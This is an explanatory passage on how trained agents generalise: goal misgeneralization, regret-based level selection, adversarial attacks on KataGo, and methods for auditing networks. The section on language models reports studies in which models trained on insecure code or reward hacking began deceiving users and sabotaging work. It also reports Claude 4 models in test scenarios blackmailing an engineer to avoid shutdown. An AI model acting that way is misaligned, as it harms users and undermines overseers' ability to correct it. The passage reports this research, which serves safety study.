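Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and that more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. The original training levels already differed in their layout and obstacles, so those kinds of variety weren't a substitute for varying the coin's position.

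Other tasks need more. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept using the location as a guide until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, in which pursuing the wrong goal costs reward. They used three grid worlds:

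| Task | What coincided in training | Share of distinguishing levels needed with random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| find the cheese | the cheese was in the top left corner | about 10% |
| find the cheese | the cheese was on a dish | about 1% |
| open chests with keys | keys were scarce, so collecting them all was useful | about 10% |

They also proved why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, the share of distinguishing levels. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at such a policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

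### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested a method in which an adversary, a second program, chooses the levels instead of sampling them at fixed rates. It chooses levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible return on the level minus the agent's own return. In the corridor with a prize of 10, a policy that follows the wall colour has a regret of 10 when the walls don't match the arrow and 0 when they do. The adversary would keep choosing mismatched corridors until the agent followed the arrow. Choosing levels where the agent's return is low can go wrong, because some levels offer little reward to any policy.

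If the policy can observe the whole level, and its highest regret across levels is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected return on any mixture of levels is at most ε below optimal. This holds no matter how rare the distinguishing levels were at the start, but it assumes an adversary that can find them.

Real adversaries collect high-regret levels from random samples, and some also edit them. In the task with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but random sampling failed. The strongest method used the exact regret and worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. When none of the training levels were distinguishing, the editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could create distinguishing levels.

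When the exact regret is unknown, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return on a level, for example by using the highest return the agent has ever had there. An agent that always follows the wall colour has never earned anything in a mismatched corridor. Its estimated regret there is 0 − 0 = 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that corridor. In the task with keys and chests, high returns on distinguishing levels were similarly hard to reach by chance, and the editing method did worse than random sampling when it used estimated regrets.

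Yang and colleagues left the coincidence in place and changed the reward. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each call judged unnecessary. The search rate on the grade-school problems fell to 0.2%, with or without the web-index tag, and accuracy didn't fall. The judge needed no information about the tag, but it had to be able to identify web searches as unnecessary for mathematics problems.

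### Finding the feature to vary

A designer who suspects that the network relies on the wall colour can randomise it. But many other details might also coincide with the arrow, and the designer may not think of the one the network uses. An adversary can search for failures without a list of details to vary, but only among the levels its generator can produce. The reward also has to be correct on those levels, which are often unusual cases that the designer didn't consider when defining it.

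de Haan and colleagues offer a way to search through the inputs of an imitation learner. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets that the expert might be responding to. They trained a single network with random sets of inputs masked, so that it could act on any set. They then ran it with different masks and fitted a linear model of how each input affected the return. In their setting, this works because the network's own actions break the coincidence between the expert's successive actions. In the corridor it would fail, since masking the arrow and masking the walls would both give 5.5 as long as the two always matched.

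Unlabelled examples from the new conditions can help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes using them to learn several different rules that fit the same training data, then choosing between the rules with a few labels. In the corridor, the arrow rule and the colour rule would give different answers for every mismatched example, so a correct label for one of them would show which rule to use. The designer still needs some examples of mismatched corridors.

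The agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to these errors. Trinh and colleagues let their CoinRun agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked after reaching the wall at the far end. Asking at random times worked considerably better. A policy that groups by wall colour would likewise be as certain after a left arrow and green walls as after the right-arrow histories on which it was always correct, because it treats them all the same.

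## When an ignored difference starts to matter

An agent can group histories correctly for everything it meets in training and still fail when the task changes. Suppose the agent in the corridor has trained on all eight histories and always turns the right way. The designer then adds a third option at the junction, a back door that gives a reward of 4 whatever the sign showed. The best plan is now to turn when the prize is 10 and take the back door when it is 1, which earns (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average.

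A policy that groups histories by the arrow alone was optimal before the change but can't follow this plan. It has to make the same choice for both prizes, so it earns 5.5 by always turning or 4 by always leaving.

| What the agent can tell apart at the junction | Best return before the change | Best return with the back door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arrow and prize | 5.5 | 7 |
| arrow only | 5.5 | 5.5 |
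| prize only | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| neither | 2.75 | 4 |

How much reward an agent loses by merging the prizes depends on the new option. If the back door gives a reward of c, between 1 and 10, an agent that knows the prize averages (10 + c)/2. An agent that has merged the prizes averages the larger of 5.5 and c. The loss is 1.5 at c = 4, peaks at 2.25 at c = 5.5, and is zero at c = 1 and c = 10.

A network can learn the missing distinction after the change if the information still reaches it. A policy that reads the whole history still receives the sign as input. Learning is harder for a recurrent network that discards information about the prize right after the sign, because it must first learn to retain that information along the corridor.

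### Which groups survive a new reward

Policy-irrelevance permitted the harmful merge because it requires only a shared best action. Q*-irrelevance would have kept the two prizes apart at the junction, but it still lets the agent merge the two arrows halfway down the corridor. If the designer adds a side door there that gives a reward of 20 after a left arrow and nothing after a right arrow, an agent that has merged the arrows can't tell when to use it.

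Model-irrelevance is safer because one of its two conditions, the one on the next group, doesn't involve the reward, so it still holds when the designer changes the reward. If the new reward also depends only on the group and the action, both conditions hold in the new task, and the agent can still act optimally with the old groups. Any new actions must meet both conditions too. The guarantee no longer holds if the new reward depends on something the groups leave out, such as corridor color when turning left in a green corridor earns a bonus.

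Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a closely related criterion. They call a grouping reward-predictive if the group determines the expected reward at every future step for any sequence of actions. Every model-irrelevant grouping is reward-predictive, but a reward-predictive grouping may not be model-irrelevant, because only expected rewards have to match. For example, a state that leads to a reward of 0.5 at every step can share a group with a state that leads, with equal probability, to rewards of 0 forever or 1 forever.

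Their test used combination locks with three dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 4, so a lock has 125 states. Each of the agent's three actions turns one dial by one digit. In the training lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random, and the agent earns a reward when the left and middle dials both show 4. Ignoring the right dial sorts the states into 25 groups.

Lehnert and Littman computed one grouping from reward predictions and another from Q*, both for the training lock. They then gave each grouping, unchanged, to a tabular Q-learning agent facing a new lock. In both new locks, the winning combination was different and the left dial turned the other way. In the first, the right dial still spun at random. In the second, the right dial worked and the middle one was broken. The results are averages over 20 runs:

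| Groups given to the agent | First new lock | Second new lock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none, all 125 states separate | baseline | baseline |
| set by hand to ignore the broken dial | much faster | much faster |
| based on reward prediction in the training lock | almost as fast as the groups set by hand | worse than the baseline |
| based on Q* in the training lock | worse than the baseline | worse than the baseline |

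The lock example shows why the Q* groups fail. In one state of the training lock, the left and middle dials are at 2 and 2. In another, they are at 1 and 3. Both states are four turns from 4 and 4, and turning either dial brings the agent one step closer. Each action has the same value in both states, so the agent may merge them. In the first new lock, the winning digits are 2 and 3. The first state now needs a turn of the middle dial and the second needs turns of the left dial, but an agent that has merged them must choose the same action in both.

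In the second new lock, the groups based on reward prediction fail because they leave out the right dial, which is now half of the combination. The agent would have done better without any groups.

Lehnert and Littman computed the reward-predictive groups in this experiment from the complete rules of the training lock, which would not be available in a realistic case. In another experiment, they learned such groups from samples on a grid of 100 cells whose goals and barriers later changed. Groups based on values merged distant corners that happened to have similar values but needed different actions in the new task. Agents using these groups almost always failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, although a good route took at most 22. The reward-predictive groups mostly merged neighbouring cells, and an agent using them needed less data to find a good route than an agent without groups.

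A designer who expects new rewards can avoid tying the groups to any one reward. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) group states by predictions of "outcomes", which are features of the environment that rewards may depend on but are defined independently of the task. They proved that such groups allow optimal transfer between tasks in which reacting to the current state is no better than following a plan fixed in advance. But the transferred policy covers only the groups that occur in both tasks, and these can be few, so Vereecken et al. transfer short skills instead of whole policies. In their experiments, these skills considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

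### Agents that have to handle many goals

If the new goal could be almost anything, there may be very little an agent can safely ignore. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this by showing that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, and that one can work these out from its policy.

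The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with the history. A goal can be to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually, to complete a sequence of up to n such sub-goals, or to complete any one of several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate P̂ recovered from the policy then satisfies

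|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible sub-goals. For example, a machine might respond to a button with an unknown probability. The agent can satisfy its goal by pressing the button 100 times and getting either at most k responses or more than k, but its first action commits it to one of these sub-goals. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so if its choice changes when k passes 30, the probability of a response must be about 0.3.

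For a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the bound is 0.075 if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and 0.024 if it can handle goals with 1,001. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at 101 sub-goals is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. So even a very capable agent may act as if a rare event never happens.

Such an agent can still treat many states alike when pursuing any single goal. But if two states differ clearly in where an action leads, its behaviour must reflect that difference for at least one goal. The theorem's goals can refer to any state, including a junction with green walls, so wall colour is no longer a distractor. If all the goals concern only the arrow, the prize and the agent's position, the same reasoning should apply to groups of states rather than individual ones. The agent would then need a model of how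 one group leads to another, but could still ignore the walls. How many states a general agent can merge therefore depends on how varied its goals are.

This doesn't apply to agents that only look one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is optimal for all goals about the next state, one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy. The agent has to choose the action most likely to reach the goal, but that choice alone puts no useful limit on the probabilities.

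Another experiment tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Because the environment was tiny, this result gives little evidence about whether the method would work on a large agent.

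The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, such as the one in the corridor. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to such agents.

A changed environment is a harder case than a changed goal. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt. The earlier theorem says that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Suppose two variables always change together. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probabilities of their joint changes, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. The direction of causation matters only if something later interferes with one of them. The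 second combination lock changed in this way when a different dial broke, and a good model of the old lock would not have predicted the new one.

### An opponent who looks for the mistake

In these examples, the task changed without regard to how the agent groups histories. An opponent in a game can do more damage by steering play towards the situations that the agent misjudges.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines positions that could follow. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters, and it trained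 with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule, a new adversary found a different weakness. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late.

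This second adversary won over 95% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet it is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. Human experts learned to carry out the attack, and the attack also worked against other Go programs without retraining.

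In Go, a group of stones that the opponent can't capture is called alive. KataGo plays as though an endangered ring were alive, so its error can be described as grouping such rings with safe positions. Ordinary self-play does little to train KataGo to separate them, because both sides run the same network. A player that misjudges its own ring usually faces an opponent that misjudges it too and doesn't attack, so the difference between a safe ring and an endangered one rarely affects who wins. As with the poker programs, strong average results did not rule out a large weakness.

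*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developer had been using the first since December 2022, starting a small share of training games, initially 0.08%, from hand-made positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is alive, and that this test might fail on large rings.

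New adversaries beat all three. Each row shows a ring attack, and more search makes the defender stronger:

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Share of games won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on hand-made rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
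| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| the same pair | 4,096 | 4% |
| program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against the attacks the programs had trained on. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary, and after nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. The attacks that still beat it also used rings, but of a different size, in a different place on the board, or with different stones inside. Humans find these variations minor and equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent the ring as a shape, even after many examples in which recognising it decided the game. The programs learned to separate the rings they had trained on from safe positions, but still grouped most other rings with safe positions.

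The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots, but they didn't test a program trained differently. They also point out that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding a new one, so training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually work.

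### Language models that generalise too widely

Fine-tuning a language model (training it further on chosen texts) changes its policy on those texts and on many others. Developers want the change to spread somewhat, since they can't train on every situation, but they have little control over how far it spreads.

The studies below measure behaviour, such as how often a model gives a harmful answer in a test. Reading their results as evidence of how a model groups contexts is an interpretation, because a model might represent two contexts quite differently and still respond similarly in both.

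In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case of training whose effects spread too widely. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, deceived users, and asserted that AI should enslave humans, although they often answered normally.

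Two experiments from the same work show that the spread depends on the context of the training examples. When the user in those examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become harmful elsewhere. When the examples contained insecure code only after a certain trigger in the text, the models' harmful behaviour in other conversations also appeared only with the trigger. One reading is that the models group unexplained security flaws with other acts of harming a user, but don't group flaws written on request with them.

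Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning without anyone choosing harmful examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a programming agent. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the other behaviours.

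In that study, the harmful training made the model behave badly both in chats and in tasks where it acted as an agent. Ordinary safety training on chats then made it behave well in chats, but the bad behaviour continued in the agent tasks.

### Language models that generalise too narrowly

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in the ordinary training of Anthropic's Claude models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing system. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chats in which they had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training didn't teach the models how to behave as agents, so in the tests they behaved like the AI systems in the texts they had first learned from, including science fiction.

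They then compared several sets of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three tests, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Rate of bad behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 22% |
| dilemmas like those in the tests, with the model behaving well | about 30 | 15% |
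| the same kind of dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| more data of that kind | about 85 | about 1% |
| advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 | about 1% |

The first kind of data hardly helped, even though every example showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. The advice data looked much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it, but it matched the largest set's result with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on the advice data also did best in a broader automated check that covered other kinds of bad behaviour.

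The quality of the answers affected how far the training generalised at least as much as the similarity of the data did. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no additional training. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model learned reasons for acting well from the successful data, and that these reasons apply in more situations than the actions themselves. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't isolate what the model learned from the reasons.

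How far training generalises can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training also improved test behaviour faster when Kutasov and colleagues varied the instructions and added tool descriptions to some of the training chats, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request. If we think of contexts as groups, the model had partly separated "chat without tools" from "task with tools", and the added descriptions made that difference a less reliable sign of when the safety training applied. This resembles placing the coin at random in some CoinRun levels.

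Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also generalized widely. A large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the training didn't carry over fully from one phrasing to the other.

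These methods haven't removed the problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of someone who directs a team studying the inside of these models, but the post sets out research plans and has no measurements to compare with those of Kutasov and colleagues.

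Narrow generalisation is especially hard to notice when developers train on the same kind of situation that they test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the bad behaviour from the test meant to reveal it, while much of that behaviour remains elsewhere.

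## Testing which histories a trained network treats alike

A test can only reveal failures in the kinds of history it includes, so a designer should list the variables to test before looking at how the network behaves. The list needs variables that must matter and variables that must not. It should also include anything that stayed constant in training, because the network has no evidence about how to treat it. For the corridor, with a lamp that was always on in training, the list could be:

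| Variable | In training | Required effect on the turn | Required effect on the critic's value at the junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arrow | varied | reverses it | none |
| prize | varied | none | changes it between 10 and 1 |
| wall colour | varied | none | none |
| lamp | always on | none | none |

### Changing one variable at a time

The designer then takes a history, makes a copy that differs in one variable, and runs the network on both. For the policy, a convenient measure of the difference is

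D(h₁, h₂) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | h₁) − π(a | h₂)|

which is 0 if the action probabilities are identical and 1 if the two histories have no possible action in common. For the critic, it is simply the difference between the two values. If the probability of turning left falls from 0.9 to 0.6, D is 0.3, although the most likely action is the same. Probabilities close to 1 can hide a change. If the gap between the network's raw scores for the two turns shrinks from 10 to 5, the probability of the better turn only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993, so it helps to record the scores as well.

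*Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, uses two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, the correct action differs between the two versions. For example, a robot has to load two equally heavy tubes into opposite slots of a 12-slot centrifuge. The first tube is already in place, and the robot is holding the second. The second tube belongs in slot 7 if the first is in slot 1, and in slot 8 if the first is in slot 2. In the second kind of pair, the equipment stands in a different place, but the correct slot is the same.

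An audit needs both kinds, because a policy that always turns left passes every test that changes only the wall colour. Software testers call such requirements metamorphic relations, meaning that related inputs must give related outputs. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gimitest* that satisfying these relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The relations are most useful when nobody knows the correct action. A designer who can't say which way a robot should go can still require it to make the mirrored choice in a mirror image of the scene.

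*Labference* records the robot's choice separately from whether the robot carries it out. In a weighing task, a system controlled by GPT picked the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight. Counting only completed trials would have made the two failed movements look like wrong choices.

Many researchers have instead relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used such maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence. In the maze game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score, so Atrey and colleagues changed the score in several ways while the agent played. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same.

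*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pong agents judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. Maps of these agents don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. The researchers' tool edits the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent. They made one change of this kind in each of 15 games, usually making the game easier. People with about half an hour's practice performed better after the change in 13 of the games, while the most robust of the ordinary deep agents lost more than half its performance in 10.

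Because the games got easier, greater difficulty can't explain most of these losses. The agents may have failed for different reasons in different games, such as relying on a coincidence or reacting badly to an unfamiliar image. A designer can use a drop in score to decide where to look, then compare pairs of histories to find which variable is responsible.

### Keeping the changed histories possible

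Editing pixels directly can produce an image that the game could never show, and the network's response to it may not reflect how it behaves in real play. Atrey and colleagues therefore change the state of the game and let the game draw the image. Even this can change more than intended. For example, moving the agent also changes its distance from every enemy. *Labference* varies each fact together with its necessary consequences, so making the sample on the balance heavier also changes the displayed weight.

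In the corridor, repainting only the last cell would give a history that starts with blue walls and ends with green ones, which can't happen. The designer has to repaint the whole corridor, reset the network's memory and feed in the complete new history. Otherwise a recurrent network's memory still contains information about the old colour. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes within one episode work poorly with recurrent agents because their memory can retain earlier changes.

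The test should include histories that are possible but that the agent never produces by itself. For example, if the agent habitually walks on the side the arrow points to, testing it on a left arrow followed by a walk on the right can show whether its turn depends on the arrow or on its position.

### Failures that need several changes

Changing one variable at a time can miss a network's dependence on duplicated information. If two signs show the same arrow, changing one may not affect the output because the other is still there. This method can also miss failures that require a combination, such as one that occurs only when the walls are green and the lamp is off. Twenty irrelevant details with two possible values each have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million combinations in total.

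Randomizing all the irrelevant details in every test history takes fewer tests than trying every combination. If a failure requires particular values of three details, one random history in eight has them, and the chance that none of 100 histories does is about 2 in a million. If it requires particular values of ten details, only one history in 1,024 has them, and the chance that none of 1,000 histories does is 38%.

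### What 1,000 pairs can show

Suppose the designer draws 1,000 junction histories in this way, changes one variable in each, and gets these results:

| Change | Required turn | Wrong results in 1,000 pairs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arrow reversed | the other one | 0 | 0.30% |
| wall colour changed | the same | 0 | 0.30% |
| lamp switched off | the same | 3 | 0.77% |

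If the true failure rate is p, the probability that 1,000 independent pairs produce no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003. With zero failures, the bound is therefore roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. The three failures in the last row show that the network doesn't always ignore the lamp, so the designer should check what those histories have in common.

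A failure rate of 0.3% can still be too high. An agent that makes 100 such decisions per episode, each with an independent 0.3% chance of failure, fails at least once in 26% of episodes. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 0.01% requires testing about 30,000 pairs without a failure.

The pairs also have to be independent. If the 1,000 pairs come from only 50 levels, and the network tends to fail on either all of a level's pairs or none of them, the audit is closer to 50 tests and the bound is 5.8%. A designer who tests 20 variables and wants 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold has to accept a bound of 0.6% for each variable instead of 0.3%.

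Most importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution that the designer sampled. Suppose the agent fails whenever an obstacle forces it to the other side of the corridor, which happens in one sampled history in 1,000. The audit then has a 37% chance of finding no failures. If every episode had such an obstacle, the same agent would fail every time. Rare but important conditions therefore need their own samples. If the designer retrains the network on the failures, the next audit needs new histories, preferably including some kinds that the retraining didn't cover.

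### Reading a variable from the encoder

Testing pairs of histories shows whether the network's outputs differ, but not whether the encoder has kept information that a later task may need. A researcher can test this for a single variable by training a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict the variable from the network's internal vector.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One probe predicted, for each square of the board, which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. The probe had 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to memorise its training data, and the researchers tested it on levels it hadn't trained on. Probes trained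 on the raw observation did far worse, which suggests that the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself.

If a probe for the arrow succeeds at the junction, the encoder hasn't merged left-arrow and right-arrow histories. However, the probe's data must not contain coincidental correlations from training. If the wall colour always matches the arrow in that data, the probe may be detecting the wall colour instead.

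A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable being probed. Suppose an internal vector contains the arrow, the prize and the wall colour, and the output layer gives them weights of 2.75, 2.25 and 0. A probe can read the wall colour perfectly, although the wall colour has no effect on the output. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is gone, either. If one entry stores the wall colour and another stores whether the walls match the arrow, a later layer can combine them to recover the arrow, but a linear probe can't reliably recover it.

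To test whether the network uses a variable, researchers change the internal vector along the direction the probe reads and see whether the behaviour changes. Bush and colleagues did this on 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes. Their changes made the agent take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for changes of similar size in random directions. When the aim was to make the agent push a box along a longer route, the changes worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

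Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. The F1 score takes both missed cases and false alarms into account, and a perfect probe scores 100:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Changes to the network that had the intended effect on the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the direction in which boxes will move | 86 | 49% |
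| the direction in which the agent will move | 72 | 7% |
| the next box | 74 | 5.5% |

The last two probes predict well, yet changing what they read rarely affects the agent. However, a weak effect doesn't rule out that the network uses the variable. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's direction successfully, but they altered several squares at once and used simpler levels. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the current square and suggest that contradictory information on other squares may have interfered.

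One can also compare the internal vectors of paired histories directly. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) uses the measure

d = E‖φ(h₁) − φ(h₂)‖² / (E‖φ(h₁)‖² + E‖φ(h₂)‖²)

The measure d is 0 if the vectors in each pair are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. The test used a maze with two rooms. The same command moved the agent twice as far in one room as in the other, but the range of possible movements was the same in both. During training, d between matching positions in the two rooms fell quickly and then levelled off.

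d can be small even when a later layer can tell two vectors apart. For (10, 1) and (10, −1), d is 4/202, or about 0.02, but a later layer can distinguish them from the second entry alone. Subtracting the average vector first raises d to 2. Comparing the d for wall colour with the d for the arrow, which the network is known to separate, is also useful.

### How far one update spreads

If the agent will keep learning, the designer may also want to know which histories' outputs will change together. To measure this, they can copy the network, take a single training step on one history, record how the copy's outputs for the other histories change, and discard the copy.

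The change in output shows how far the update spreads, but not whether this is helpful. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) stresses that the answer depends on the objective, and measures the change in the error L at another history:

L(h₂ after the step) − L(h₂ before the step)

A positive number means the update did harm. In the linear model of the corridor, a step that raised the estimate for "left, 10, blue" by 1 also raised the estimates for "left, 10, green" and "right, 10, blue" by 0.5. If all estimates start at 0, the squared error falls from 100 to 90.25 for "left, 10, green" and rises from 0 to 0.25 for "right, 10, blue".

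The inner product of the gradients approximates such effects for small gradient steps. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for directly measuring the change in the squared temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target for a single recorded step. This avoids the approximation. It also takes less computation because it doesn't require a gradient for every history in the test.

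If a training step on a blue corridor also improves the estimate for the matching green one, the network can transfer what it learns between them. This doesn't show that the network already gives them the same value. The result also depends on the optimiser and on when in training the designer measures it.

### Detecting lost memory without knowing what is missing

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that, unlike all the tests so far, doesn't need a list of variables. It compares two ways of estimating the value of the same policy from the same summary z of the history.

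Both are cases of a method called TD(λ), whose target is a weighted average:

(1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

Gₙ is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the discounted value estimate for the summary that follows. With λ = 0, the target is G₁, which bootstraps after a single step. As λ approaches 1, the target becomes the actual return. The λ-discrepancy is the typical difference between the resulting values:

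Λ = √E[(Q⁰(z, a) − Q¹(z, a))²]

Here Q⁰ is the estimate with λ = 0, Q¹ is the estimate with λ = 1, and the average is over the situations the policy encounters. Any two different values of λ can replace 0 and 1.

One-step bootstrapping assumes that z is Markov, meaning that z and the action contain everything in the history that helps to predict the next reward and the next z. Averaging actual returns doesn't assume this. The two estimates agree if z is Markov and generally differ otherwise.

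Suppose the agent in the corridor example forgets the sign immediately and always turns left. The returns after the four possible signs are 10, 1, 0 and 0. In the corridor, however, the agent's summary is the same for all four signs and has a value of 2.75, so one-step bootstrapping assigns 2.75 to every sign. The discrepancy at the sign, where the agent last had the information, is √((7.25² + 1.75² + 2.75² + 2.75²)/4) = 4.2. At the junction, where the agent needs the information, both estimates are 2.75, so the discrepancy is zero.

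| What the agent remembers | What it does | Discrepancy at the sign | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | always turns left | 4.2 | 2.75 |
| the arrow | follows the arrow | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| the arrow and the prize | follows the arrow | 0 | 5.5 |

The agent in the second row has the largest discrepancy but loses no reward. It has forgotten the prize, which affects its values but not its best action. A positive discrepancy therefore shows that the summary has lost information relevant to value, but the agent may still act well.

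Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation can come from only one state. They also proved that if it is positive for one policy, it is positive for almost all policies. Suppose the prize is always 10 and a forgetful agent turns left with probability p. The average return is 10p after a left arrow and 10(1 − p) after a right arrow, while bootstrapping gives 5 for both. The difference is 10 · |p − ½|, so the only exception here is the policy with p = ½. Repeating the test with a slightly different policy exposes such exceptions.

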